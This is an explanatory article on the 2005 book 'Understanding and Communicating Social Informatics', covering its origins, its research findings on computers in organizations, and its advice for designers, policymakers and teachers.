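# "Understanding and Communicating Social Informatics" by Rob Kling, Howard Rosenbaum and Steve Sawyer

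## What is the book, and why was it written?

*Understanding and Communicating Social Informatics* is a short scholarly book by Rob Kling, Howard Rosenbaum and Steve Sawyer about what happens when organizations and societies adopt computers. Information Today, of Medford, New Jersey, published it in autumn 2005. Social informatics studies information and communication technologies (ICTs, the book's term for computers, software, networks and telecommunications) together with the people and organizations that use them. The authors wanted to gather the findings of some thirty years of this research and persuade designers, policy analysts and teachers to use them.

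Kling, the lead author, earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Stanford and taught for 23 years at the University of California, Irvine, before moving to Indiana University in 1996. There he was a professor of information science, computer science and information systems, and directed the Center for Social Informatics. He died in May 2003, aged 58, more than two years before the book appeared. His co-authors were both associate professors when it came out, according to the publisher's news release (Information Today, 2005). Rosenbaum taught information science at Indiana and studied electronic business, e-government and community networks. Sawyer was a founding member of the School of Information Sciences and Technology at Pennsylvania State University, where he studied how people take up and use ICTs.

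### The field and its name

Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer define social informatics twice, as Sheila Corrall pointed out in *Book Review* for the web magazine *Ariadne*. The looser definition, on page 3, is "the systematic study of the social aspects of computerization". The formal one, three pages later, describes a field that draws on several disciplines to examine how people design and use ICTs and what results from this, on condition that the research considers the technologies' "interaction with institutional and cultural contexts".

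The condition in this definition makes the subject the relationship among technology, institutions and culture, so a study of the technology alone falls outside it. Kling (1999), in *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?*, gave the example of a survey that merely counts how many people use the Internet for some purpose. Such a survey is not social informatics, though a researcher in the field might well use its numbers. Kling (2000), in *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change*, described a case that does qualify, the web boards on which Indiana University students held class discussions. To understand a web board, a researcher has to know who has permission to read it and write on it, and whether a given class tolerates jokes or advertisements there, neither of which is determined by the software alone. The definition does not prescribe a particular method.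 Kling compared the field to urban studies and gerontology, which are also defined by their topic.

The formal definition dates from a workshop, Advances in Organizational and Social Informatics, which Kling organized at Indiana in November 1997 with a $34,862 grant from the US National Science Foundation. According to the grant record (National Science Foundation, 1997), the most important of the workshop's three objectives was to articulate two emerging domains of research. Organizational informatics covers ICTs used by members of organizations, such as an office team's shared software. Social informatics includes all of organizational informatics and also the public's use of the Internet outside work.

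Accounts of when Kling coined the term "social informatics" disagree. Corrall reports that William Dutton, director of the Oxford Internet Institute and writer of the book's foreword, dated it to the early 1980s, more than a decade before Kling began to promote the term actively. A short review in the journal *Program*, also titled *Understanding and Communicating Social Informatics* (2006), gives 1996. In Kling's own account, no one person coined it. He recalled that several researchers met at a workshop on digital libraries at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1996 and noticed that they had no good label for their kind of work. They considered "social analysis of computing", "interpretive informatics" and "socio-technical systems", and "social informatics" came up as "the least offensive alternative of the group".

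These accounts can be reconciled if Kling used the phrase early and his colleagues adopted it in 1996, but there is little sign in print of his early use. Kling's studies with Suzanne Iacono from 1984 to 1989 laid much of the field's groundwork, but Sanfilippo and Fichman (2014), in *The Evolution of Social Informatics Research (1984-2013)*, found that the two did not clearly label them as a body of social informatics work. The phrase does appear in the title of a 1989 article by A. Ursul, "On the shaping of social informatics", which is on the reading list in Morrison (2010), *Socio-technical Network Analysis*, a doctoral examination essay. So 1996 is a good date for the naming of this research community, but not for the first appearance of the phrase.

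### From workshop report to book

The idea for the book came out of the 1997 workshop. According to Corrall, its first purpose was to capture the substance and enthusiasm of that meeting and to launch the new field with a monograph. By January 1999 Kling was citing the manuscript as forthcoming from his center at Indiana, under the title *Information Technologies in Human Contexts*. It then had five authors: Kling, Rosenbaum, Sawyer, Holly Crawford and Suzanne Weisband. A year later, *Social Informatics in the Information Sciences* (Sawyer and Rosenbaum, 2000) still listed it as forthcoming. A version appeared on the center's website, and Morrison cites it as a 2000 report with a new title, *Learning from Social Informatics*.

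This draft had readers well before the book was published. In March 2004 the sociologist Barry Wellman (2004) wrote to a mailing list recommending the workshop to anyone interested in the field's origins, and wondered whether Kling's website was still online after his death. Another member, Christina Courtright, replied that it was, and that a 210-page report from the workshop could still be downloaded there. The book followed eighteen months later. It is about the same length, at 216 pages, but Crawford and Weisband are no longer listed as authors. The publisher's page for Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer (2005) gives September as the publication date, and the news release went out on 17 October.

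It is unclear how much of the text Rosenbaum and Sawyer wrote or revised after Kling died in May 2003. Morrison says the book was still in progress then, but she cites no source, and elsewhere in the same essay she gives the five-author report the title of an article that Kling wrote alone. There is firmer evidence that the book's design was in place at least three years before his death. Kling's 1999 description of the manuscript already lists the character of the field, its key ideas, how to teach it, and how to communicate it to scholars and professionals. According to Morrison, the 2000 report also had the same three areas of application as the book: design, policy and education.

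### The complaint that opens the book

The first section of the first chapter is titled "The Disconnection Between Popular and Scholarly Discussion," according to Information Today's contents list. Kling had been making this complaint in articles for years, and those articles show what he meant.

Around 2000, journalists and academics were asking whether online shops would take business from physical ones, whether distance education would empty colleges, and whether digital libraries would empty library buildings. Kling thought these questions were important, and urgent because people could still influence how the new services turned out. He objected that the answers usually rested on an oversimplified idea of how technology changes society.

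Kling's example of the style was *Wired* magazine. In its January 1998 issue, the journalist George Gilder wrote that computing power had grown a hundred millionfold since the 1950s, and the computer scientist Danny Hillis described the coming of a new civilization in a few high-spirited paragraphs. Kling granted that the best pundits are entertaining and provocative, and can have an opinion ready in the week an issue comes up. But they rely on anecdote, bold assertion and their own experience, and they do not encourage anyone to investigate. He doubted that such writing could help people who had to choose equipment, decide which data to keep, or organize training for an insurance company's claims system.

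Kling contrasted Gilder's hundred million with much smaller figures for productivity growth. Output per hour of labor in American business outside farming grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1973, but by only 1.1 percent a year from 1973 to 1996. Yet by the late 1980s American firms were putting about half of their capital spending into computers and telecommunications. Economists called this the productivity paradox, after Robert Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Kling reported two explanations that would allow for computers having been worthwhile: some economists blamed the way productivity was measured, and others thought the benefits were merely late. He also cited a 1998 estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson and Loren Hitt that, among heavily computerized firms, those with unsuitable organization lagged those with suitable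 organization by 10 percent. The figures undermine the assumption that more computing power directly increases output, whatever a firm does with it.

Kling's remedy was to ask more specific questions, though he admitted that they "don't lend themselves to lively sound bites". When a pundit announces that the Web will give the public better information than ever before, a researcher in social informatics asks when it will, for whom, under what conditions and for what purpose. For example, one person reading about an illness online may be trying to choose a doctor, and may end up trusting that doctor more, while another may be looking for a way to do without doctors.

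The other half of the complaint is about the scholars. They had produced useful studies but published them in the journals of computer science, information systems, information science, communications and several social sciences, and each field had its own vocabulary. Kling wrote that even specialists had trouble locating important work, and that the name "social informatics" was partly an attempt to help them and outsiders find it. Mason (2006), in his review *Understanding and Communicating Social Informatics*, read the book as joining the two halves into one argument, that popular ideas about robot servants or the end of high-street shopping are wrong because no integrated body of knowledge exists to correct them. That reading goes further than the evidence supports, since a magazine columnist can ignore a well-organized literature as easily as a scattered one. Still, a book could help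 with the scattered research, even if it could not change the tone of *Wired*.

### Three kinds of research

Participants in the 1997 workshop also sorted the field's research by aim into three orientations, which the first chapter explains. Sawyer and Rosenbaum define them most fully. Normative researchers recommend alternatives for professionals who design, install, use or make policy about ICTs. Analytical researchers develop theories about ICTs in their institutional and cultural settings, or collect evidence toward such theories, so that what they learn in one place applies in others. Critical researchers examine a technology without automatically accepting the goals and beliefs of the people who commissioned, designed or installed it, and they consider how it might fail as well as how it should work.

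A single study can be both critical and normative. Sawyer and Rosenbaum describe a law firm that had begun to develop an expert system, a program that applies fixed rules, to take over the coding of documents for use as evidence in civil lawsuits. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied the daily work of the clerks who did the coding. Because it often required judgments too complex for fixed rules, she recommended a system that would help the clerks instead of replacing them. Sawyer and Rosenbaum offer the case as an example of critical research because Suchman did not take the firm's goal for granted, but her recommendation was normative.

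### Readers and plan

In the preface the authors describe the book as an overview, "designed to be short, readable in pieces", and meant for their colleagues and for others who want to think about computing from a social perspective. The introduction is more specific. Corrall lists the four audiences it names:

- people developing curricula for courses on ICTs and social change
- those who teach or do research in the field
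- analysts of ICT policy
- funders of research programs on ICTs and social behavior

The book is not addressed to students of ICT or working ICT professionals. The authors call them an important audience for the research but refer them to more accessible books and articles. This can confuse readers, because the third chapter is called "Social Informatics for Designers, Developers, and Implementers of ICT-Based Systems". The authors hoped to reach practitioners indirectly, through their teachers and through researchers. In the sixth chapter, they ask researchers to take responsibility for communicating the field's ideas to the profession.

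The book has seven chapters. Chapter 1 introduces the field. Chapter 2 contrasts two views of technology. The direct-effects model, or technological determinism, holds that a technology's features alone determine its social consequences, while the sociotechnical view, which the book adopts, considers a technology together with the people, practices, rules and support that make it work. The chapter then presents the general findings of the research. Chapter 3 applies the research to design, and chapter 4 applies it to public policy, with a case study and a history of policy analysis in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. Chapter 5 covers teaching, particularly of computer science and information systems students. Chapter 6, on communicating the research to professionals and other academics, is the longest at forty pages. Chapter 7 reviews the findings and argues that social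 informatics should become the core of how people understand computing, rather than remain a useful alternative approach. A glossary of 60 terms, more than 350 references and two appendices on the 1997 workshop fill most of the remaining pages.

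## What did the book say research had found about computers in use?

The book's second chapter argues against the direct-effects model. Few people would defend that model if asked. All the same, Sawyer and Rosenbaum found it in many analyses of computing, in the form of three assumptions that the analysts rarely stated:

- ICTs act directly on organizations and on social life.
- Their effects depend mainly on how they process information.
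- New ICTs are so much more powerful than older technologies that they in effect decide how people will use them, and with what results.

The book's example was the American campaign to connect public schools to the Internet. Supporters expected the connection to improve learning and prepare children for jobs in an "information society". But most teachers at the time could not use networked computers in their lessons without training and continuing help, and most schools kept their computers in separate laboratories, where their use was often unconnected to the curriculum. A school would have to change its training, rooms and courses before the connection made much difference. Even then, someone would have to explain how using a computer improves learning.

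The sociotechnical view counts such training and help as part of the technology itself. Kling also included techniques, such as voting schemes, and pointed out that all the parts depend on one another. In 2000 Kling set the two views side by side, and these are some of the contrasts he drew:

| | Tool view | Sociotechnical view |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing a system | Happens once | Is a continuing social process |
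| Effects | Direct and immediate | Indirect, and on different time scales |
| Incentives to change | No problem | May conflict, and may need restructuring |
| Politics | Bad or irrelevant | Central, and sometimes a help |
| Infrastructure | Fully supports the system | Needs extra skill and work from people |

Kling applied the idea to two electronic journals founded in 1997, both with working software. *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* opened each submission to three months of signed public discussion, followed by confidential review. Its board included senior European researchers, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences printed an annual edition. Zoltan Nadasdy of Rutgers University designed the other, *The Electronic Journal of Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, to run without editors. Anonymous readers scored the articles, and at the end of each month the software accepted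 or rejected each article based on its average score. By the end of 1999, the first journal had accepted 58 articles. The second had posted six and accepted none, although Nadasdy had invited about 100 senior scientists to contribute. He maintained that the concept worked and that people just had to come around to using it.

A comparison of two journals in different disciplines is weak evidence, and researchers in artificial intelligence may have been more willing to publish online. Still, Nadasdy's program worked as he had designed it, so a technical fault cannot explain why it attracted so few authors.

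### The nine findings

Chapter 2 sorts its findings into three groups, on the social, technical and institutional nature of ICTs. The social findings take up half of the chapter's twenty pages. They are that people interpret and use ICTs in different ways, that ICTs enable some actions and relationships and constrain others, that ICTs can be used to alter existing structures of control, and that some of the people affected can end up worse off.

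Much of the evidence comes from studies of work in the 1970s and 1980s. Kling summarized them as showing that computers sometimes improved people's jobs and sometimes degraded them. Clerks fared worse on average than professionals, but some secretaries gained more than the workers, mostly women, who processed transactions in the back rooms of banks and insurance companies. Kling attributed much of the difference to occupational power, meaning how strong a position a group of workers holds in its organization. In *Social Informatics* (2005), Sawyer gave a later example of uneven effects. University course-management software may benefit some students and put extra pressure on some teachers, while administrators use it to collect evidence about the performance of both.

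The technical findings are that ICTs serve for communication as well as computation, that their consequences have important dimensions in time and space, and that they rarely cause social transformations. Sawyer and Rosenbaum illustrate the effect of time with a local government department that installs new ICTs to become more efficient. The staff soon depend on the equipment, as intended, but nobody maintains or upgrades it systematically. It becomes unreliable, and after some years the department does its job less well than before. Someone evaluating the project in its first year would have judged it a success.

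The claim about social transformations is the boldest of the nine, and the book gives it only about a page. Michael Cullen (2009), in a review with the same title as the book, reported it as the claim that ICTs rarely transform society *alone*. The word "alone" makes the claim easy to defend, perhaps too easy, because no technology, railways included, has ever operated without people and institutions. The claim is more useful as advice to managers. Cullen describes the book using it to argue against the "magic bullet" theory of new technology and the billions of dollars that, by the authors' account, large failed corporate projects waste each year.

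The two institutional findings are that social and technical consequences are embedded in institutional contexts, and that ICTs often have important political consequences. The long argument about centralization is good evidence for both. Some analysts expected computers to centralize organizations, because senior managers would get detailed information about the shop floor, the editorial room or the classroom. Others expected the reverse. Careful studies found some organizations that had centralized and others that had decentralized, and reviews of those studies by John King in 1983, and by Joey George and King in 1991, did not support either general prediction.

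Kling and his colleagues had found a likely reason in their research on American city governments in the 1970s. In some cities, the city manager's office or the finance department controlled computing tightly, and the technical staff were often centralized too. In others, departments such as police and planning ran their own systems with their own staff, and more of the systems served departmental managers. So the existing distribution of power influenced what each city built. The systems, and their use in decisions such as the annual budget, then tended to strengthen the groups that had the most control over them. Kling called this pattern reinforcement politics.

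### The seven teaching ideas and the status quo

The fifth chapter has a different list, with seven key ideas for students: context affects what ICTs mean and do; ICTs are not value neutral and create winners and losers; their effects are multiple and often paradoxical; their use has ethical aspects; they are configurable; they follow trajectories; and their design, development and use evolve together. The list closely follows a table that Sawyer and Rosenbaum published in 2000.

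The first three ideas overlap with the findings of chapter 2. The last three are about how a technology takes shape, which the nine findings hardly cover. ICTs are configurable because each organization assembles its own collection from separate components, many of them nearly commodities, and can reprogram the result. Each component also has a trajectory, a series of past versions that guides the next one. And people keep adapting a system after it is installed, which Sawyer and Rosenbaum call "design in use". But the teaching list has no separate entry for the claim that ICTs rarely cause social transformations.

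One item differs in substance between 2000 and 2005. The 2000 table adds that trajectories "favor the status quo", meaning that a new system often maintains or strengthens existing relationships of power. The 2005 book's heading is only "ICTs Follow Trajectories". The omission alone is poor evidence that the authors had changed their minds, because other entries in the list also became shorter, including those on ethics and configurability.

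Sanfilippo and Fichman report that by then some researchers in the field disagreed about whether ICTs favor or reinforce the status quo. They cite four papers from 2000 to 2003, including Sawyer and Rosenbaum's, without saying which side each one took, and they regard the disagreement as the start of self-criticism in the field. They still find the claim in work from 2006. Sawyer wrote in 2005 that a new system can "both reinforce the status quo and motivate resistance". The city study supports a narrower claim than the sentence in the table, namely that computing strengthened the groups that controlled it, which were usually the groups that already had power. If a weaker group gained control of a system, the same mechanism would work against the status quo.

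### Lotus Notes at Price Waterhouse

Cullen names the introduction of Lotus Notes at a consulting firm among the book's case studies. Kling told the story at length in his articles, calling the firm by its real name, Price Waterhouse, in 1999 and "Alpha Consulting" in 2000. Notes combined e-mail, discussion boards and shared databases of documents. Price Waterhouse bought 10,000 copies for its staff in 1989. The head of information systems was concerned that consultants in Boston, Toronto and San Francisco might be working on nearly the same problem without sharing what they knew. He thought Notes was so powerful that staff would adopt it without persuasion, and he decided not to show them examples of its use in case these limited their imagination.

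The researcher Wanda Orlikowski studied how people at the firm used Notes. The junior consultants, called associates, were the largest group of intended users, but they used it little, and many gave up at the first frustration. The partners, who were older and more senior, used it modestly. The firm's own computing staff and its tax specialists in Washington used it more.

Kling attributed the pattern to how the firm paid and promoted people. The firm reviewed associates every two years, and they were either promoted or left. In the first few rounds, about half of them lost their jobs. Those who became partners could expect more than $300,000 a year. To keep their jobs, associates had to bill clients for nearly every working hour. Learning Notes took 20 to 30 hours, and the firm provided no training account for that time. At the 1991 rate of about $150 an hour, an associate would have needed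 a client willing to pay $3,000 to $4,500 for the associate to learn a program of uncertain value.

Partners had job security that Kling compared to university tenure, so they were free to experiment. The tax specialists did not depend on billable hours either, and they also stood to gain from using Notes, because sending advice on new tax law to offices around the country could show that the Washington office was worth its cost. This difference suggests that free time was only part of the explanation, since the partners had it and still used Notes only moderately.

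Kling also pointed out that young people were the most reluctant to use the new system in this case, contrary to a popular belief of the time that those raised on video games would take to any new system without training.

Everyone had the same software, from the same employer, at about the same time, so the features of Notes cannot explain why the groups differed. The comparison is weaker evidence that incentives were decisive, because the associates also had no examples of successful use by people in their position. Either the incentives or the lack of examples might have been enough to put them off.

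Ernst & Young, the second firm Kling discussed, created a Center for Business Knowledge, and by 1997 it had 22 networks of consultants, each covering an industry, a technology or a type of organizational reform. A consultant on a six-month assignment spent half the time writing up lessons from projects in Notes, prompting colleagues to add theirs, and pruning the databases. The firm had thus made sharing part of some consultants' jobs. But it had also supplied examples, staff and editing, and it was using Notes several years later than Price Waterhouse, so its case does not distinguish between the two explanations. Kling warned that practice at both firms might have changed since the studies.

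### Clerks, controllers and paper

Suchman's study of the law firm's clerks is one of the studies that examined work closely before recommending how to computerize it. Kling used such studies to explain why offices had not become paperless, as many people in the early 1980s had forecast. People who work with documents annotate them, compare two versions side by side, and assemble long reports from several sources. Paper suited these tasks better than the screens of the 1990s did.

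Air traffic controllers worked in a similar way. Besides watching their displays, they recorded each flight on a small strip of paper and handed it to a colleague when the plane entered the next block of airspace. In 1993 IBM tried to automate the strips using a database with 65 fields, which Kling thought rather complicated for controlling planes in real time. The US aviation authority later abandoned the project, at a cost of several hundred million dollars.

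These cases are now dated. Suchman objected to fixed rules written in advance, and today's language models do not work from such rules, so her evidence cannot settle whether software could do the clerks' coding now. Kling also said that offices still compared documents on paper partly because a 24-inch monitor cost about $1,500, a reason that no longer applies.

Airline reservations were an exception. Kling explained that airlines managed to do without paper tickets because this made reissuing them cheaper and because passengers write very little on a ticket. Before automating anything else, someone could therefore check whether people write on the documents they use.

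### Can the findings predict anything?

The research is most convincing as evidence against claims that computers always have a particular effect. For example, several sound studies found organizations that decentralized after computerizing, so computers don't always centralize organizations. The research is much weaker evidence against claims about what usually happens. Even if computers centralized three out of four organizations, the literature would still contain both results. Ruling that out would require counting cases in a representative sample, and a collection of case studies isn't a representative sample.

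Prediction is harder still, because "context matters" is compatible with any outcome. A manager can't use it to predict what will happen until someone specifies which part of the context will be decisive. The Notes case does suggest a testable forecast, that most staff will not learn a system if they must bill their hours and cannot bill the time they spend learning it. A firm could check its billing rules before buying the software, and the forecast could turn out wrong. Occupational power can also be used to make forecasts if the researcher ranks the groups beforehand. If the researcher instead decides which group was powerful by looking at who did well, the explanation is circular and no outcome could disprove it.

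Sawyer himself came close to this criticism a year after the book appeared. Sawyer and Tyworth (2006), in *Social Informatics*, listed four of the common findings, including paradoxical effects and unequal benefits, and wrote that they are worth reporting but "do not constitute new insight". They argued that progress would depend on learning which actions, events and arrangements magnify or suppress these effects. The neighboring field of information systems has had a similar difficulty. Benbya, Strich and Trieu (2025), in *Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research*, write that the field has historically concentrated on a technology's intended benefits and treated its unintended consequences as anomalies to deal with after they surface.

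Sawyer's research on American estate agents tested some economists' prediction that residential agents would disappear because the Internet would make information about houses free. Sawyer and his colleagues found that the agents quickly became skilled users of the Internet, mobile phones and digital forms. In 2005 he reported that their number had grown by 10 percent over the previous ten years.

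This is good evidence that the agents had not disappeared, and therefore that free information was not enough to remove them within a decade. Why they stayed in business is less clear. House sales boomed for much of that period, which would have attracted agents with or without the Internet, and a count of agents does not measure whether each one earned more or less. The economists were wrong, but they had predicted an outcome and given a mechanism for it. In his short account, Sawyer explains after the fact that the agents adapted, but he does not say which other occupations would.

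### Two objections

In his 2006 review, David Mason doubted that the cases in the book revealed anything lasting. He thought many of them were at least partly about a mismatch between what organizations expected and a then completely new technology. In his view, the industry had since learned to build modular programs that work together, companies such as Microsoft spent thousands of hours on usability research, and users had grown up with computers.

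He is right about part of the Notes story. A consultant today would not need 20 hours to learn a shared document system, so the bill of $3,000 or more would be very small. But Notes was equally new to every group at Price Waterhouse, so newness cannot explain why some groups used it and others did not. Consultants who know the software would also still need time to write up what they know for colleagues who may be competing with them for the same promotion. Ernst & Young had to assign people to that task, and for an associate it would be unpaid work on any software.

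Ronald Day, who taught at Kling's old school at Indiana, raised a more philosophical difficulty in 2007. He observed that the usual definitions of social informatics assume that social forces cause changes in technology and that technology causes changes in society. The definitions also mention "institutional and cultural contexts", but they do not explain how these differ from the social context. Day doubted that culture could cause changes in this way. A new billing rule can change behavior much as a push moves a cart. A culture's language and stories instead make some ways of thinking about computers available and others hard to express, and a researcher cannot study that relation by looking for effects. But Day thought that Kling's own writing about how people talk about computers was broader than the definitions allowed.

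Kling had already answered the complaint that "context" is vague. He wrote in 1999 that social context is a specific matrix of social relationships, not a "cloud" hovering above people and technology, and in the consulting firms it consisted of the incentives for sharing information. This is a good answer when the context is an institution with rules that a researcher can look up, but it does not help with culture, which the definition also includes. Kling's explanation of Lotus Notes relies on pay, promotion and job security, and would work just as well if the definition left out the word "cultural".

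## What did the book ask of designers, policy analysts, teachers and researchers?

### Designing the work along with the software

According to Cullen, the authors begin the third chapter by saying that users and designers formed one intellectual community in the 1950s and 1960s, and that modern software designers rarely understand the conditions in which their users work. Kling had given a different account in *Content and Pedagogy in Teaching About the Social Aspects of Computerization* (1996). He wrote that until the early 1970s most computer specialists worked in organizations of their own, socially distant from the groups that used their mainframes, and that minicomputers and then PCs brought a growing share of them closer to the users.

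The two histories may be about different people. A scientist who wrote programs for other scientists in 1960 knew their work well, but a programmer in a bank's computing center might never have met a teller. From the 1970s, a growing software industry also employed people to write programs for offices they would never see, while other specialists moved into such offices.

Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer call the usual way of designing software designer-focused. A developer divides a job into tasks, based on his or her own idea of the work, and writes software for each. In social design, the developer first watches people do the work in their workplace, looking for skills they use but could not list, and then plans the software and working practices together. A designer-focused task list for the law firm's clerks, for example, would have included reading a document and assigning a code, but not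 the judgment this required. A table on page 42, which Corrall found useful, compares the two approaches on 14 dimensions.

Kling also had an ethical reason for this advice. In 1974, long before the book, he wrote that designers should apply "person-centered standards" and build systems that promote "a sense of personal competence and authority" (Robbin, Hara and Day, 2005, *Social Informatics Education in I-Schools*).

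The chapter treats usability, or how easily people can operate a system, as only a partial response to the problem. Kling's colleagues had learned this when they tried to start online debates about articles in two electronic journals, one on artificial intelligence and one on postmodern culture. They built discussion software that worked, but readers did not use it. Kling quoted the writer Howard Rheingold, who advised designers of online communities to find out why people had spent hours a day, for years, exchanging plain typed messages. Sawyer later argued more generally that treating projects as a matter of good interface design does little for their long-term success.

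Microsoft's usability research, which Mason took as a sign of progress, does not remove this difficulty. A usability test usually measures whether a person can complete a set task on a screen. The associates at Price Waterhouse might have completed such a task and still avoided Lotus Notes, because they could not bill anyone for the time they spent on it.

Designers cannot anticipate everything, even through careful observation, so Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer expect design to continue after installation. Sawyer and Rosenbaum report that organizations often abandon or reshape groupware, teaching software and manufacturing control systems, with consequences the designers did not foresee. A project therefore needs staff and money for changes after the system goes live.

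Social design is most practical when a developer builds for one workplace. A company that sells the same program to thousands of offices cannot observe them all, and what suits one may hinder another. Because ICTs are configurable, the people who install the program could do some of the observing instead. They would have to work without a universal checklist, since Kling warned in 1999 that design guidelines that ignore context fail the professionals who rely on them.

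Sawyer and Rosenbaum do not say whether the law firm built the system Suchman proposed or how well it worked, so the case does not show that social design produces better systems.

### Laptops in place of textbooks

The main example in the policy chapter is the replacement of school textbooks with notebook computers. Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer may have had Texas in mind, where the State Board of Education was discussing such a plan in September 1997, two months before the Indiana workshop. The board's chairman, Jack Christie, wanted laptops to replace textbooks for the state's 3.6 million schoolchildren, according to *Laptops may supplant books* (Cornwell, 1997).

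Other board members objected. Education Week's *Texas Chairman Touts Laptops in Lieu of Textbooks* (1997) quoted one who called laptops a luxury while children were not learning to read, and another who said training every teacher to use one effectively would cost an "astronomical" amount. Governor George W. Bush supported the plan but preferred to try it first in a few large districts. Publishers already sold textbooks on CD-ROM, but few schools were buying them.

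Sawyer and Rosenbaum's argument about connecting schools to the Internet also applies to laptops. A school can hand out a textbook and expect a teacher to know what to do with it, but laptops require repairs, training and new lesson plans. If the budget covers only the machines, someone else has to find the money for the rest.

Texas later ran into these difficulties. In 2009 it gave school districts much more freedom to choose digital materials. The Texas Tribune's *Legislation Promotes Growth of Digital Textbooks* (2009) reported that the changes still did not fully fund the hardware some districts wanted, and that teachers still needed much preparation, particularly in remote areas. A trial in a few large districts, as Bush had suggested, could have missed that problem. A year later, the state was seeking electronic supplements to update its science textbooks. According to The Texas Tribune's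 *Are Electronic Supplements a Textbook Solution* (2010), science teachers said that many schools lacked the technology to use them, and expected local districts to pay more even if the state saved money.

Shapley, the researcher who led the evaluation of the Technology Immersion Project, a Texas laptop program, told Government Technology that providing the equipment was the simple part. She said that laptops made no difference unless teachers were ready to use them in their lessons, and that most of a school's teachers had to support the change. She agrees with Sawyer and Rosenbaum about what a school needs, but her comments don't show how much pupils learn from laptops when their teachers are well prepared.

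It is also not clear from the Texas debate what social informatics adds, since a board member with no evident connection to the field had already raised the cost of training in 1997. To be more useful than he was, a policy analyst would have to estimate how many hours of training each teacher needed, who would pay, and which districts could not afford it.

The rest of the chapter is a history of policy analysis. The American part covers the Office of Technology Assessment (which advised Congress), the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, the Department of Commerce and several private institutes. The European part covers Britain's Programme on Information and Communication Technologies and the European Commission's Information Society Project Office.

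### Teaching students to question a system

In the fifth chapter, Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer observe that employers wanted more people with ICT skills while fewer students were graduating with them. They also give what they call a "disturbing summary" of ICT degrees, which usually covered social informatics only thinly. Cullen reports that they thought Australian and European programs did better.

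Kling had described some of the reasons in 1996. Many North American departments of computer and information science offered a course on the social aspects of computing, but few required it. Some computer scientists dismissed these as "soft courses". Economists had taken over some business schools and attacked courses on human behavior in general. Social science departments treated technology as a side topic and taught it only if a faculty member was interested.

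Robbin and colleagues looked for social informatics courses in the 56 library school programs accredited by the American Library Association. Most offered at least one course on information policy, and often that was the only course that might count as social informatics. The count is rough because the researchers worked mainly from titles and short descriptions. They pointed out that a course called "Digital Library" could be about building one, managing one or studying its social effects, depending on the teacher. The count also doesn't cover computer science degrees, which were one of the chapter's main concerns.

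Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer wanted students to learn "informed critical thinking". Robbin and colleagues describe this aim with long quotations from a work they cite as "Kling et al., 1996", which is not in their reference list. The quotations appear to come from the 2000 report that became the book. According to these passages, students should learn that "clear-cut answers" are rare, and should examine a system from the point of view of each group it affects, as critical researchers do.

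Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer recommended teaching through case studies, internships and projects on something local, such as a system at the students' own university. They wanted social questions taught throughout the technical curriculum, with different material for each discipline.

Kling gave an example that would suit such a class. In 1996 a newspaper reporter called him about software that deleted games from employees' PCs. One easy response is that the company owns the machines and does not pay people to play. Another is that searching a PC is like going through someone's desk. Kling wanted students to go further and ask how managers and workers got along, whether the company preferred to win its employees' commitment or to control them, and whether the same employees were working unpaid overtime or taking work home.

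The authors list four obstacles to teaching social informatics. Teachers of computing have to be persuaded that the subject is worth including, and the research is scattered across many disciplines. Students find it hard to connect the concepts with their own experience, and they arrive with fixed ideas about technology. Robbin and colleagues also noted that Kling never explicitly discussed training in research methods. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to practice social design, because programming courses do not teach students how to watch people work and understand what they are doing.

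### Does computing need its own social science?

Mason rejected the reason for teaching the subject and could not see why information systems needed a special body of knowledge. He wrote that physics and biology are just as open to distortion and misuse, and that "all sciences need to be applied with due regard for the human consequences".

He would be right if the courses had only an ethical purpose. Kling himself compared ethics courses in computing to teaching physicists about nuclear weapons, but he called his own reason for the courses "much more mundane". Most computer systems are in organizations, and the people who build and run them have to analyze social choices as part of their ordinary work. Unlike a physicist measuring the mass of a particle, the head of information systems at Price Waterhouse needed to know how the firm paid and promoted its consultants.

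This answers Mason on what students should learn, but it does not show that the subject needs its own discipline. By Kling's own account, many business schools already taught the organizational side of computing in their information systems courses. The book's main recommendation, to include social questions throughout existing degrees, could also succeed without the name "social informatics".

### Reaching the people who build systems

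In the sixth chapter, the authors address their fellow researchers. Corrall counts 24 pages on reaching ICT professionals and eight on reaching other academics. The authors discuss two difficulties in reaching the professionals, who may not see the research as relevant and have many others competing for their attention.

In his 1996 article, Kling wrote that a substantial fraction of computer specialists read only a narrow technical literature, while most social research on computing appeared elsewhere. The two main computing societies he discussed had groups on computers and society, but he called these groups "rather marginal oases" whose members got little support from their universities and companies.

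The authors suggest that researchers should:

- learn more about ICT professionals and redesign their research accordingly
- publicize their findings to the profession
- hold regular forums with professionals
- provide continuing education
- create research-based "ICT extension services"
- manage the competition from research and consulting firms

For academic readers, Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer propose raising the profile of social informatics, creating more places to publish, making better use of online access, starting new research initiatives and winning more support from institutions.

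The phrase "extension services" recalls American agriculture, where universities employ advisers who take research findings to farmers. Those advisers can recommend a variety of wheat that has done well on similar soil nearby, but an ICT adviser who took the book's findings seriously would have to study each firm's pay, politics and working habits first. That would take many advisers, and Cullen reports the authors' estimate that only several hundred people worldwide were doing social informatics research.

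Consulting firms have another advantage, because they can offer managers a definite recommendation. A researcher who believes that clear-cut answers are rare has less attractive advice to offer, even if it is more accurate.

Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer ask researchers to "shoulder the responsibility" for this work, but researchers may face the same incentive problem as the associates at Price Waterhouse. If a university promotes its staff for journal articles, a talk to programmers does little for their careers. The authors also seek more institutional support for research, which could help if it rewarded this kind of teaching too.

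Neither Corrall nor Cullen mentions a trial of any of these measures, and Corrall calls them "suggested strategies". A later example suggests that a regular forum is at least feasible. The Association for Information Science and Technology holds an annual social informatics symposium, and the call for papers for the twentieth, in *SIG-SI Symposia*, invites industry practitioners and policymakers as well as researchers. The call does not show how many practitioners came, or whether any of them designed a system differently afterwards.

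## How was the book received, and what became of the field it promoted?

At least nine reviews and notices of the book appeared between April 2006 and June 2009. Sheila Corrall, Tom Wilson and David Mason published theirs within about a month of one another in spring 2006. All three noticed that the authors were campaigning for their field as well as describing it, but they disagreed about how much this harmed the book.

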